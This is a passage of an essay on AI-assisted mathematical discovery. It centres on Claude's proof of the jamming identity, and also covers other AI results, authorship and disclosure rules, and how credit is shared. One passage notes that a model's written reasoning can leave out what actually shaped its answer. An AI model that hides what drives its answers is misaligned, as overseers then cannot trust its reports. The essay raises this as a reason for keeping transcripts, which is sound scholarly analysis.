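The 24 references in Parisi and Zamponi's preprint do not include the 2017 paper. The abstract mentions the numerical evidence and the team's failure to prove the identity, so a reader could easily conclude that no analytic argument existed. Live Science went further and wrongly reported that a decade had brought no progress towards explaining why a + b = 1. Parisi and Zamponi do not explain the omission. They may have regarded the 2017 argument as too heuristic to count, or forgotten it.

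Only the direct proof was therefore new in 2026. The identity and an analytic argument for it already existed. Claude's training data may well have included the 2017 paper, which is public, but the calculation with f(1 − f) uses none of its steps, so Claude did not simply reproduce a proof that its users had overlooked.

### Did Claude recognise what it had found?

The published proof is valid within the theory it assumes, so it satisfies the truth condition. In the first version, Claude had the central idea but not yet a valid proof, so nobody can name one prompt at which the discovery happened. This fits Kuhn's view that many scientific discoveries can't be dated to a single moment.

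Recognition was easier than in the case of oxygen because the physicists had told Claude what to look for. Zamponi recalled the prompt to Physics World as "If a + b = 1, can you prove why?" Claude presented its answer as a proof of the identity, but this is weak evidence of recognition, since language models also present faulty arguments as proofs. Claude's repair of its own argument is better evidence, but the physicists had to find the inconsistencies first, and they already knew what a proof would mean for the theory of jamming. The physicists and Claude therefore shared the recognition, though less unevenly than in the case of Erdős problem 1196.

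A discovery can involve luck. In 1928 mould landed by chance in one of Alexander Fleming's dishes of bacteria, and he noticed that the bacteria near it were dying and followed this up. Nobody knows how often Claude would find the jamming proof from the same starting point, so Claude may have been lucky to try f(1 − f) early. A lucky guess would not have been enough, because Claude still had to connect f(1 − f) to marginal stability.

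Live Science raises the possibility that Claude merely trawled the literature and matched patterns. Zamponi considers the question moot because Claude saw a way forward that he and Parisi had not. Reichenbach's distinction supports him on the proof's validity, but how Claude reached the proof does matter to whether it counts as discovery. If Claude had copied the proof from an obscure paper, it would have been just as useful to the physicists, but whoever wrote that paper would have made the discovery.

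### Is recombination enough?

A sceptic could still object that Claude only recombined known techniques, because test functions, the maximum principle and the Fisher–KPP equation are all textbook material.

Whether this is an objection depends on what kind of creativity a discovery requires. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way.
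- Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an established way of thinking.
- Transformational creativity changes the way of thinking, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before.

Choosing f(1 − f) was exploratory because it was a new move within a standard technique. Noticing that an equation from the theory of glasses has the form Fisher used to model the spread of genes was combinational. Nothing in the proof was transformational. Parisi's invention of fullRSB is a far better candidate. But if only transformational work counted as discovery, most published theorems would not be discoveries either.

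Mathematicians are often frank about how much they reuse. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects responses to the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October. In one, Roman Sauer repeats the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks in their bag. Sauer's trick is to replace a manifold, a space that looks flat from close up, with a related object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert extended the work in another. Both papers and the trick then appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, in Sauer's view, could hardly be further apart. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". If Sauer's use of an old trick where nobody expected it to work counts as discovery, a model's should too.

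A better form of the objection is that this particular combination was too easy. Zamponi's concession that a pure mathematician might have found the proof gives this some support. But difficulty is separate from novelty. Newton and Leibniz each discovered calculus, even though the other's work shows that someone else could do it. Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A proof that a specialist could have found, but apparently never did, can still be new in history.

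### Erdős's unit-distance problem

A useful comparison is another AI result from the same spring, on a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. As Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* explains, nine points in a line give eight such pairs and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. A large grid with carefully chosen spacing does better, because a circle around one grid point can pass through many others. Erdős showed that this produces about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this must happen for every arrangement.

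In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the argument and nine commentaries. In that version, for arbitrarily large n, some sets of n points have at least n^(1 + ε) pairs at unit distance, where ε is only about 6 × 10^(−38) but does not shrink as n grows. Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, later raised ε to 0.014, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem*.

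Sawin also explains why people had missed the argument. Erdős's grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form x + yi with whole x and y. Larger number systems of the same general kind each have a degree, which works roughly like a number of dimensions. The natural way to generalise Erdős's construction is to choose one system and take more and more of its points. This gives Erdős's bound again for every system, so there is no sign that changing the system would help. The model instead kept the size of the points fixed, let the degree grow, and projected the high-dimensional lattice onto the plane.

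Other mathematicians had come close. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had tried to build a counterexample from systems of bounded degree. He had also considered letting the degree increase, but found it "very scary" because such attempts take a long time and often fail. He suggests that AI may be better able to keep going with such attempts without getting overwhelmed.

The unit-distance result is a clearer discovery than the jamming proof. The fact itself was new and contradicted what most experts believed, whereas nobody had seriously doubted the jamming identity, a + b = 1. More people had also thought about the unit-distance problem. Only a few physicists had worked on the jamming identity, while Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about Erdős's problem.

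However, people missed the two arguments for similar reasons. Daniel Litt, also at Toronto, says some open problems turn out to have short solutions because the people working on them have fixed on the wrong approach or belief, or because the solution needs ideas from a field they do not know. In the unit-distance problem, most people believed Erdős and did not look for a counterexample. In the jamming problem, Parisi and Zamponi were looking for a hidden relation between two functions, and the techniques that worked were more familiar to specialists in differential equations.

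Timothy Gowers of Cambridge suggests measuring how difficult such a proof is to find by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it, with extra weight for surprising hints. For the unit-distance result, the first hint is "Look for a counterexample". Gowers thinks the full list would be fairly short, and much shorter than for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2015 solution of a related problem, which needed several surprising ideas. The list for the jamming proof would probably be shorter still: use a test function, build it from f, and go back to the full hierarchy to show that f is never negative. This partly supports the sceptic's complaint that the proof was easy. But the hint that there was no need to look for a deep relation would have surprised Parisi and Zamponi, so Gowers's measure would give it extra weight.

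Experts also differed on how original the unit-distance argument was. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Arul Shankar, who had read the model's reasoning, concluded that such models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". These views are compatible in Boden's terms, since Bubeck denies that the work was transformational and Shankar praises a creative use of existing number theory.

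In a concession much like Zamponi's, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard says she believes the experts who studied the model's solution could have found a counterexample themselves in the same amount of time. But she adds that without the model's solution, nobody would have had a reason to bring those experts together to look for one. Similarly, Zamponi's imagined specialist had probably never seen the jamming conjecture.

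Wood also points to a problem with novelty that is peculiar to AI. The model's paper did not properly cite closely related ideas in the literature. Mathematicians would assume that a human author who did this did not know the earlier work and had the ideas independently, but they cannot assume this of a model trained on much of the literature. The same doubt applies in principle to the jamming proof, although Parisi and Zamponi name no earlier source for the choice of f(1 − f), and the choice makes sense only for the particular equations that f and p₁ obey.

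Sawin's general view of what AI contributes is available only at third hand. InternetUA's *ШІ допоміг закрити наукову суперечку, що тривала понад 10 років* (2026), a Ukrainian article about the jamming proof that relays Gizmodo's report through another outlet, paraphrases him as calling AI an excellent tool for finding hidden patterns and literature that people may miss. This description fits the jamming proof well but is a poorer fit for Sawin's account of the unit-distance result, in which the model pursued an approach that showed no early sign of working. The article adds, without clearly attributing this to Sawin, that neural networks cannot yet generate fundamentally new scientific concepts without experts.

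Human and machine discovery seem to differ in how the work begins. Litt notes that a mathematician chooses a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results have come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some. The jamming proof falls between the two. Parisi chose the question because he had cared about it for years, and Claude worked on that one question. As for the work that follows, Zamponi told Live Science that using AI has forced him to reconsider what he means by reasoning, intuition and creativity.

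### AI mathematics by December 2026

Most of these judgements were made between May and July 2026, and some were soon outdated. In May, Gowers was relieved that the unit-distance result was a counterexample rather than a proof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. But he also bet that AI would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked.

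OpenAI's release of 372 results in October bore out the bet. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) classify only 78 of them, or 21 per cent, as counterexamples. Most of the results prove or disprove a general statement. OpenAI described 63 per cent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42 per cent of the results. Ninety of the results concern problems on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, and Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the 372 as worthy of a Fields Medal. The results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, so OpenAI can't have used the swarms of thousands of agents it had used before.

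Some of these results were more than clever uses of neglected techniques. Tim Santens, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, had considered a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis "complete science fiction". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) refers to the "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers and expects mathematicians to use them in many new ways once they understand them. By Kuhn's standard, people had learned that these ideas existed but often not yet what they were. It may take years to judge whether any of them is transformational in Boden's sense, as it often does with human work.

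*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis, open since 1859, concerns the points where a certain function is zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. djbinder describes the leading AI systems as superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. In mid-2025, the news was that they could match the world's best high-school students.

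The jamming preprint and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared less than six months apart. The jamming proof is short and uses standard tools because the problem turned out to need nothing more, so we can infer little from it about the hardest problem an AI model could solve by the end of the year.

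## Why Claude is not listed as an author

Claude found the central idea of the jamming proof and wrote the first draft, but the byline names only Parisi and Zamponi. They describe Claude's role prominently, as part of how they reached the result. At the end of the abstract, they say they obtained the proof through interaction with the model and verified it themselves, and they explain who did what in a section on the strategy of the proof. They do not mention Claude in the acknowledgements, where they thank only the other three members of the 2014 team, for the earlier collaboration.

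They had little choice about the byline, because neither the preprint server nor the journal would have accepted Claude as an author.

### The rules

Several papers listed ChatGPT as an author soon after OpenAI released it in November 2022, and publishers reacted within weeks. The preprint server arXiv, where Parisi and Zamponi later posted their proof, refused to allow this for two reasons quoted in infoDOCKET's *AI* (2023): a computer program cannot take responsibility for a paper, and it cannot agree to the server's terms and conditions. Under arXiv's current policy, authors must report any significant use of text-generating AI and may not list it as an author. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all of it, however they produced it.

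The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, took the same position that February. COPE (2023) adds that AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare whether they have a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements.

The most detailed rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), and many journals outside medicine use them too. According to ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these criteria:

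1. They contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. They drafted the work or reviewed it critically.
3. They approved the version for publication.
4. They agreed to be accountable for the whole work, which means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

ICMJE explicitly excludes chatbots from authorship, on the grounds that they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. In January 2026, the committee announced an update that added a section on AI (ICMJE, 2026). Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors also should not cite an AI system as an author, and under its *Use of AI by Authors*, editors may treat undisclosed AI use as misconduct.

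IOP Publishing, whose journal published the jamming proof, applies the four criteria in its *Ethical policy for journals*. Its separate policy, *Generative AI Tools*, does not explicitly bar AI from the byline, but it describes the tools as unable to be "legally accountable for published work", which leads to the same result. The policy otherwise allows authors to use AI to suggest hypotheses, write code and draft text, as long as they check the output. If the AI contributed materially, they must disclose this in the acknowledgements, naming the model and explaining how they used it and how thoroughly they checked its work.

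The preprint's acknowledgements contain no such statement, although its strategy section gives the same information. IOP's suggested wording, in which the authors "used" a tool "to support" some task, would also have been an odd way to describe what Claude did here.

Claude would probably meet the first two ICMJE criteria. The committee wrote them with medical studies in mind, but if a student had found the test function and drafted the proof, few people would deny that the contribution was substantial. The third criterion is approval of the final version, and no one has reported that Claude gave it. ICMJE warns against excluding colleagues by denying them the chance to approve, but that chance would have meant little here, because Claude would very likely have approved the paper if asked, and its approval would have given readers no further assurance. The case against listing Claude therefore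 rests on accountability.

### Must every author answer for the work?

All these rules rest on the argument that authors must answer for their work and an AI system cannot, so an AI system cannot be an author. The conclusion follows, but journals do not apply the requirement to human authors as strictly as the argument implies.

IOP makes an exception for authors who have died, allowing them on the byline if they made a significant intellectual contribution and a relative or legal representative agrees. A dead physicist cannot approve a late revision or look into a suspected error, and the relative who gives consent usually can't explain a derivation. Parisi and Zamponi took over these duties for Claude's part of the proof, just as surviving authors can for a dead colleague. The difference is that the dead author knew, while doing the work, that they could be called to account for it.

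In 2015 two large collaborations at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson with 5,154 authors. Nobody on that list could vouch for every detector, program and calibration. ICMJE requires only that authors answer for their own parts, know who is responsible for other parts, and have confidence in the integrity of their colleagues. IOP goes further and accepts the established customs of "big science" even where they depart from the four criteria.

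Enforcement is flexible too. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv may now suspend authors for a year if their paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. arXiv usually holds all co-authors jointly responsible, but with a team of thousands it would leave the collaboration to identify and punish whoever posted the paper without clearance. The statement that every signatory is fully responsible for everything evidently doesn't apply literally to a list that long.

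A more defensible requirement is that a paper's authors can together answer for all of it, and that others can hold each author to account for at least their own part. Members of a large collaboration meet this requirement, and the dead author met it while alive.

But it isn't clear why every author must be accountable if at least one is. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger has listed his computer as a co-author for decades, under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, without obvious harm. Mathematicians in his field know that Ekhad is a machine and that Zeilberger is responsible for its results. Parisi and Zamponi could have listed Claude in the same way, and readers could still have contacted either of them about the paper.

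If Claude could be an author, co-authors less careful than Parisi and Zamponi could say that a mistake lay in Claude's part, just as a member of a collaboration may say that a mistake lay in someone else's detector. But the collaboration has another person to ask, whereas nobody would be responsible for Claude's part. That would tend to be the hardest part of the paper, which the human authors were least able to do themselves. I think this is the best reason for the rule, and it has more to do with how people behave than with what machines are.

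### Can an AI system answer for its work?

Taking responsibility for a paper includes answering questions about it and correcting mistakes, and Claude did that when it repaired its early version of the proof. This is hard to reconcile with IOP's general statement that AI tools "lack the ability to think critically" about what they produce.

But the repairs took place in one conversation, before publication. A reader who now doubts the argument that the function f never becomes negative can paste the paper into a new conversation, ask about it, and may well get a good answer. Another reader may get a different answer, and neither would be the author's position, because nothing Claude writes in one conversation commits it in the next. Language models also sometimes accept mistaken objections, so even if Claude admitted an error, that would not establish that there was one. Human authors who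 change their minds can publish a correction under their own names, and everybody can rely on it.

Being accountable for a paper also means being open to penalties. A year's suspension from arXiv would be a nuisance for Zamponi, and arXiv might then require him to get several papers through peer review before he could post freely again. That risk gives physicists a reason to check a proof before signing it. Claude faces no comparable penalty. If arXiv refused every paper that listed Claude as an author, it would be punishing other users of the model.

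Anthropic could in principle answer for Claude by signing the licence and declaring a financial interest, which would deal with COPE's legal objections. But Anthropic did not supervise this conversation, and it could hardly vouch for every proof its customers obtain. If it employed mathematicians to check the proofs, those mathematicians would be the ones accountable.

An AI system of this kind cannot be held responsible for its work, and that would still be true if it could prove much harder theorems. It might change for a system with a lasting memory, a stable identity and somebody legally bound to act for it. Editors may have to revisit the current rules, which treat the incapacity as permanent.

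### Does the byline mislead readers?

The opposing worry is that a byline without the main contributor misinforms people. Medical editors have long objected to ghostwriting, in which a drug company pays an unnamed writer to draft a paper for well-known doctors. The jamming paper is not ghostwritten, since its strategy section openly describes Claude's part, but reference lists, citation counts and CVs use the byline and leave out that section. Physicists who know the paper only from a reference list will assume that Parisi and Zamponi found the proof.

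Defenders of the rules reply that disclosure solves the problem, and for anyone who opens the paper it largely does. ICMJE concedes that authorship does not show what anybody contributed. Readers could not learn from the byline "Parisi, Zamponi and Claude" whether Claude had the central idea or corrected the English, but they can learn it from two sentences in the text. Because databases reproduce abstracts, Parisi and Zamponi's disclosure there reaches more people than a statement in the acknowledgements would.

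Disclosure does depend on honesty. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters on medical journals, in which only 3.3 to 5.7 per cent of authors disclosed using AI to prepare their manuscripts. The share who used it is probably higher. The most common use disclosed to the JAMA journals was polishing language, so we can learn little from these figures about how many people conceal a machine's proof. The temptation to conceal a proof is greater, though, because a proof can make someone's reputation.

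Editors are poorly equipped to deal with concealed AI use. An editorial in a journal on university teaching, *Authorship Statement for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, describes the unclear boundary between human and machine contributions as a "veracity problem" for readers and reviewers. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025) reports that editors at a COPE forum were unsure what to do about suspected but undisclosed use, and that the advice was to ask authors about it without accusing them. Careless authors can be suspended from arXiv over evidence such as an invented reference or a leftover instruction from the model. There would be no such evidence against someone who copied out a correct proof by Claude and didn't disclose it.

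Allowing AI authors would not help with this, because anyone willing to hide Claude's part from the disclosure statement would also leave it off the byline. Even when authors are honest, citations omit the disclosure. Publishers could fix that by recording AI contributions in the data that accompany a citation. IOP expects standards for such metadata to develop but does not yet require them.

### Claude's part in CRediT terms

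IOP suggests that authors describe their contributions with a taxonomy such as CRediT, a standard list of fourteen roles. Funding acquisition, resources and visualization hardly matter for the jamming paper. The table assigns the other eleven roles based on the preprint and the physicists' interviews.

| CRediT role | Parisi and Zamponi | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | chose the problem and the goal | |
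| Methodology | decided to start with the numerical study | chose the test function |
| Investigation | directed the work through prompts | studied the equations numerically |
| Software | | wrote the C++ program |
| Formal analysis | | derived most or all of the proof |
| Validation | checked the proof | reproduced the 2014 values |
| Data curation | deposited the transcript | |
| Writing, original draft | at least the remarks on why they had missed the proof | wrote down the proof |
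| Writing, review and editing | edited the draft and cut obscure passages | corrected inconsistencies |
| Supervision | oversaw the model, by their account minimally | |
| Project administration | prepared the paper for publication | |

Claude would have the leading part in five roles: methodology, investigation, software, formal analysis and the original draft. Some of these assignments are debatable, because CRediT defines formal analysis as the study of data and has no role specifically for finding a proof. The decisive step is therefore split between methodology and formal analysis. The number of roles is also a poor guide to their importance, since writing a program to reproduce known values gets its own line, just as deriving the theorem does.

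IOP recommends CRediT for describing what each author did, which leaves out Claude's work because Claude is not an author. If Parisi and Zamponi filled in the form only for themselves, they would have to leave software and formal analysis blank or claim work that Claude did. Leaving them blank would at least be accurate. A better form would also list contributors who are not authors, marked as such, so that readers could see that Claude did most of the derivation and people did the checking. It would still not show how much each contribution was worth, a limitation that ICMJE acknowledges in contribution statements generally.

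### The transcript as a public record

Parisi and Zamponi also published their conversations with Claude, which goes beyond what IOP normally requires. The publisher encourages authors to provide prompts and outputs, and may require them in fields where AI is central to the research method.

A transcript lets readers check claims they would otherwise have to trust. They can see whether f(1 − f) first appeared in a prompt or in a reply, how serious the early inconsistencies were, and whether "minimal supervision" is a fair description. An authorship line could not answer these questions, and although a disclosure statement could give the authors' account, readers would need the transcript to check it.

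The transcript shows what the model wrote, but not everything that led the model to write it. Researchers have found that a model's written reasoning can omit things that influenced its answer. The transcript also can't show whether something in the training data suggested the idea. And it doesn't make the work repeatable the way a published program does, because the same prompts may produce different replies and Anthropic will eventually retire Opus 4.7.

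If publishing transcripts becomes normal, authors could try a problem in fifty conversations and deposit only the one that worked, which would make the model look far more reliable than it was. The norm should therefore cover failed attempts on the same problem. The norm will also be harder to follow for larger projects. A determined reader can get through forty prompts, but not the combined output of thousands of agents. Authors will also have good reasons to withhold parts of some transcripts, such as confidential data or colleagues' unpublished ideas.

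Zamponi defends the practice on principle. He told Physics World that if an AI sparks a genuinely new idea, its "thought processes" should be public record. Nobody asks this of human mathematicians, who may throw away their notebooks, but accountability justifies asking it of an AI. People can ask Zamponi years later how he came to an idea, and a false answer can embarrass him. Claude won't remember the conversation, so the record has to be made at the time.

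The condition that the idea be new is less convincing. Authors often cannot tell at the time whether an idea is new, and if it turns out to be borrowed, the transcript is more useful because it may show where the borrowing happened. IOP's test for disclosure, whether the AI contributed materially, would also be a better test for transcripts.

A paper needs an accountable author even when a complete transcript is available. Readers can use the transcript to trace an error, but someone still has to correct or withdraw the paper. Parisi and Zamponi have taken on that duty for the jamming proof, including the steps they did not devise.

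## How credit should be divided between people and an AI system

Parisi and Zamponi answer for every step of the jamming proof, but that does not entitle them to the credit for every step. People also use the word "credit" for three different things:

- Causal contribution is the part someone played in bringing about the result.
- Deserved praise is the admiration someone earns through skill, effort or judgement.
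- Career reward is what universities, funders and prize committees give out, such as jobs, grants and medals.

Causing an outcome, earning praise for it and benefiting professionally from it often don't go together. Someone who buys a winning lottery ticket causes their own wealth but earns no praise for it, and a student may earn praise for a theorem and still not get a job. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues similarly that a trace of who influenced what cannot show whether the AI's part should reduce a person's professional credit. Even a complete transcript of the conversation with Claude can therefore establish only who influenced what in the proof, not how the credit should be divided.

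### Who has a claim?

In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) divide AI-assisted research into four stages: formulating the problem, finding a solution, verifying it and explaining it to people. In the jamming case, people formulated the problem and verified the proof, Claude found the solution, and both worked on the explanation.

People who contributed earlier are harder to place in this scheme. Charbonneau, Kurchan and Urbani have the same claim as Parisi and Zamponi to the 2014 equations and the conjecture, but no claim to the new argument. Wyart's group contributed nothing to the proof, but its relation between forces and gaps is the main reason to want one. Citation is the usual way to credit such work, and Parisi and Zamponi cite both groups. They do not cite the 2017 derivation of the force-gap relation, so Franz and Sevelev, who helped derive it, go without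 credit.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes that credit should follow causal intellectual contribution. Under this proposal, an AI system would earn substantive credit if it generated the essential hypothesis, designed the decisive experiment or proof, and produced the central interpretation, and if the discovery would probably not have happened without it. Claude designed the jamming proof, but people supplied the hypothesis and most of the interpretation. Few human co-authors would meet all four conditions either, so it makes more sense to credit each contribution separately.

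The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) takes the opposite position, that credit belongs only to humans, not to automated systems. This is reasonable for career rewards, since Claude has no use for a job or a medal. But applying the same rule to causal contribution would misstate the history of the proof. If nobody may credit Claude with the test function, readers will credit Parisi and Zamponi, who say they did not find it.

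Anthropic trained the model, and *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) counts training as a separate contribution, alongside choosing problems and running the search, and digesting the results for other people. But Anthropic's contribution was general. A telescope maker deserves credit for the telescope, though not for each comet astronomers find with it. The comparison is imperfect because a telescope does not choose where to look, whereas Claude chose f(1 − f), but that choice gives Anthropic's staff no special claim to a theorem about spheres.

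Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett report in *What does generative AI mean for science?* that in February 2026 a team of four physicists listed Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, as a co-author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. This avoids naming a machine as an author, but it risks giving an employee personal credit for a model's work.

The mathematicians whose work trained Claude have the most diffuse claim to credit. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes a March 2026 report warning that training "uses the work of the mathematical community in an opaque way" and threatens the norms of attribution. Nobody can say which texts made Claude likely to try f(1 − f), and a list of everyone who has written about test functions would be useless. As a practical compromise, the Leiden Declaration says that authors should actively look for the sources that made a result possible, and state in the paper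 if they cannot attribute it properly.

### Less praise but full blame

*Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, by Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, argues that people who use AI may earn less praise for their successes while remaining fully to blame for their errors. Carelessness is enough for blame, even if someone meant no harm and did hardly any work, whereas praise requires effort, talent or sacrifice. Using a language model reduces how much of these a person needs, but it does not excuse carelessness.

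The same reasoning leads to what Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, call an achievement gap. A machine helps to produce something valuable, and no person can claim much of it as their own achievement. They assess achievements by four variables:

- the value of the result
- the person's causal contribution, which must not be mere luck
- the cost to the person in effort, time or stress
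- how voluntary the person's commitment was

Working with Claude did not change the value of the jamming proof, and the physicists chose to do it. It took them less effort than finding the proof themselves would have. They had spent years on the problem, but much of that time went into looking for a hidden relation, and the proof was found in a different way.

A person's causal contribution depends on how they worked with the machine. Danaher and Nyholm distinguish people who supervise a machine from those who maintain it and those who follow its orders. Supervisors contribute the most, because they still make the plans, but even they can lose credit when a machine works independently. Danaher and Nyholm's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its designers built and supervised it, but its winning moves surprised them, so they could not claim those moves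 as their own. Parisi and Zamponi are in much the same position with f(1 − f). But the theory of jamming, which they helped to build without AI, is as much their achievement as before.

### Objections to the asymmetry and the gap

The asymmetry between praise and blame looks smaller when we compare them for the same task. If the proof had contained an error, readers would have blamed the physicists for failing to catch it. They therefore deserve praise for checking it well and finding the inconsistencies in Claude's early version. They cannot claim praise for the test function, but nobody would have blamed them for a bad one that they had rejected. The asymmetry applies better to someone who publishes a model's output without reading it, since that person deserves plenty of blame if the output is wrong and no praise if it is right.

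Effort is also an unreliable measure of achievement, as Danaher and Nyholm acknowledge. Mozart's operas would be no less of an achievement if he had found them easy to write, and finding an easier way to do something can itself be an achievement. Parisi could claim a little of this kind of praise for thinking of using Claude when he and Zamponi were stuck. But the idea was not rare by 2026, and it deserves less praise each time someone repeats it.

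*The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) separates a weak claim, that automation removes some achievements, from a strong one, that it leaves people with fewer overall. Danaher and Nyholm give good reasons for the weak claim, but the strong one needs evidence that the losses outweigh the new opportunities. Erdős problem 1196 shows how hard the losses and opportunities are to compare. Lichtman lost the chance to prove the conjecture first, but the model's rough argument gave him and Tao the chance to write a much better proof. Liam Price gained recognition for a single prompt, though the prompt was a small achievement by Danaher and Nyholm's criteria.

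Tigard's reply to Danaher and Nyholm, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, accepts their general worry about automation but disputes that achievement gaps are the flipside of responsibility gaps. A responsibility gap arises when a machine does harm and nobody is clearly to blame. The two are worth keeping apart because the victims of a harm may have a right to an answer from somebody. If nobody deserves the praise for f(1 − f), no one has suffered an injustice, so there is no need to find a person to take it.

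### How people assign credit in experiments

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested these ideas in 2023 on 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who produced a blog post, skimmed it and published it. Depending on the version, Robin wrote the post by hand, used a standard language model, or used a model fine-tuned on Robin's own earlier writing. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

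Robin received less credit for using the standard model than for writing by hand, by about 25 points in the US, 19 in the UK and 12 in China. A programming error ruined this comparison in Singapore. Blame did not fall significantly in any of the other three countries, and in the UK it rose by 11 points. This supports the asymmetry, although the researchers caution against comparing credit and blame scores directly because participants rated them on different scales.

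Robin lost much less credit with the personalised model, and the difference from writing by hand was not statistically significant. Participants may have given Robin credit for the earlier writing that went into the model. If so, they might also give Parisi and Zamponi some credit for the years of theory behind their prompts. But Robin only skimmed the post, whereas the physicists checked the proof carefully, so they would probably lose less credit than Robin did.

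In another study, *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) examined how much credit the AI itself should get. They surveyed 155 employees of a large technology company, all of whom had used generative AI. Participants imagined writing a text at work with a partner, who was an AI system for 77 of them and a colleague for the other 78. Participants chose who should be an author for each kind of contribution, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from −3 (the participant is sole author) to +3 (the partner is sole author).

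| What the partner did | AI partner | Human partner | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 | yes |
| Elaborated on ideas | −1.17 | −0.69 | yes |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 | no |
| Wrote an equal share | −0.67 | −0.16 | yes |
| Turned notes into a coherent text | −0.04 | 0.17 | no |
| Wrote the full text | 2.05 | 2.70 | yes |

The AI usually received less credit than a colleague for the same work. For new ideas, the contribution most like Claude's, the gap was small and could be due to chance. Participants also gave the AI a score of about 2 for writing the full text, which corresponds to making the AI the primary author and only acknowledging the human. This is nearly the reverse of publishers' byline rules.

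These results reflect people's views on office writing and may not carry over to mathematics. They also cannot show whether people are right to give an AI less credit. A participant may have underrated the AI's work, or may have recognised it fully but seen no point in rewarding a machine.

### Navier–Stokes and the idea of forcing

In the jamming case, people supplied the conjecture and Claude found the route to a proof. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* describes a dispute from September 2026 in which the reverse may be closer to the truth. The dispute concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether their solutions always stay smooth or can break down, or "blow up".

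Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing a possible way to make solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations blow up. Their method, forcing, uses a term in the equations that most experts leave out because they expect it to make no difference. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster took up this approach with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using Anthropic's models. On 15 August they proved blow-up for the simpler Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. An internal OpenAI model then proved it for the full Navier–Stokes equations.

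Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI's team had turned to forcing after hearing rumours of his work with Alpöge, and that the model had needed only one prompt. He also said that OpenAI had offered him sole authorship of a paper that would acknowledge its model, but had wanted to exclude Alpöge, who worked for a competitor. OpenAI had not responded when the article appeared, so these claims come from only one side of the dispute.

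Buckmaster insisted that the key ideas belong to Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba, and said Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. The two would get very little credit if it went to whoever finished the proof, but everyone after them knew from their idea where to look, much as a student given the hint to use f(1 − f) would have known how to start on the jamming proof. They therefore have a stronger claim to the Navier–Stokes result than the 2014 team has to Claude's proof.

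This holds whether or not Buckmaster is right about the rumours. If he is, OpenAI also owes him and Alpöge credit for showing that forcing could work. If OpenAI's team had settled on forcing independently, it owes Buckmaster and Alpöge less, but it owes Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the same. The alleged offer of sole authorship also shows that a byline may be a poor guide to who contributed, since it would have named one person for a result that depended on at least three others and a model.

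Some experts doubt that a solution with forcing settles the problem they care about. In a post on the blog collection Planet Musings (2026), the physicist Matt Strassler notes this dispute and says the proof is very hard for people to interpret. These doubts affect the total credit, but not who should get more of it.

### Unpublished ideas in private prompts

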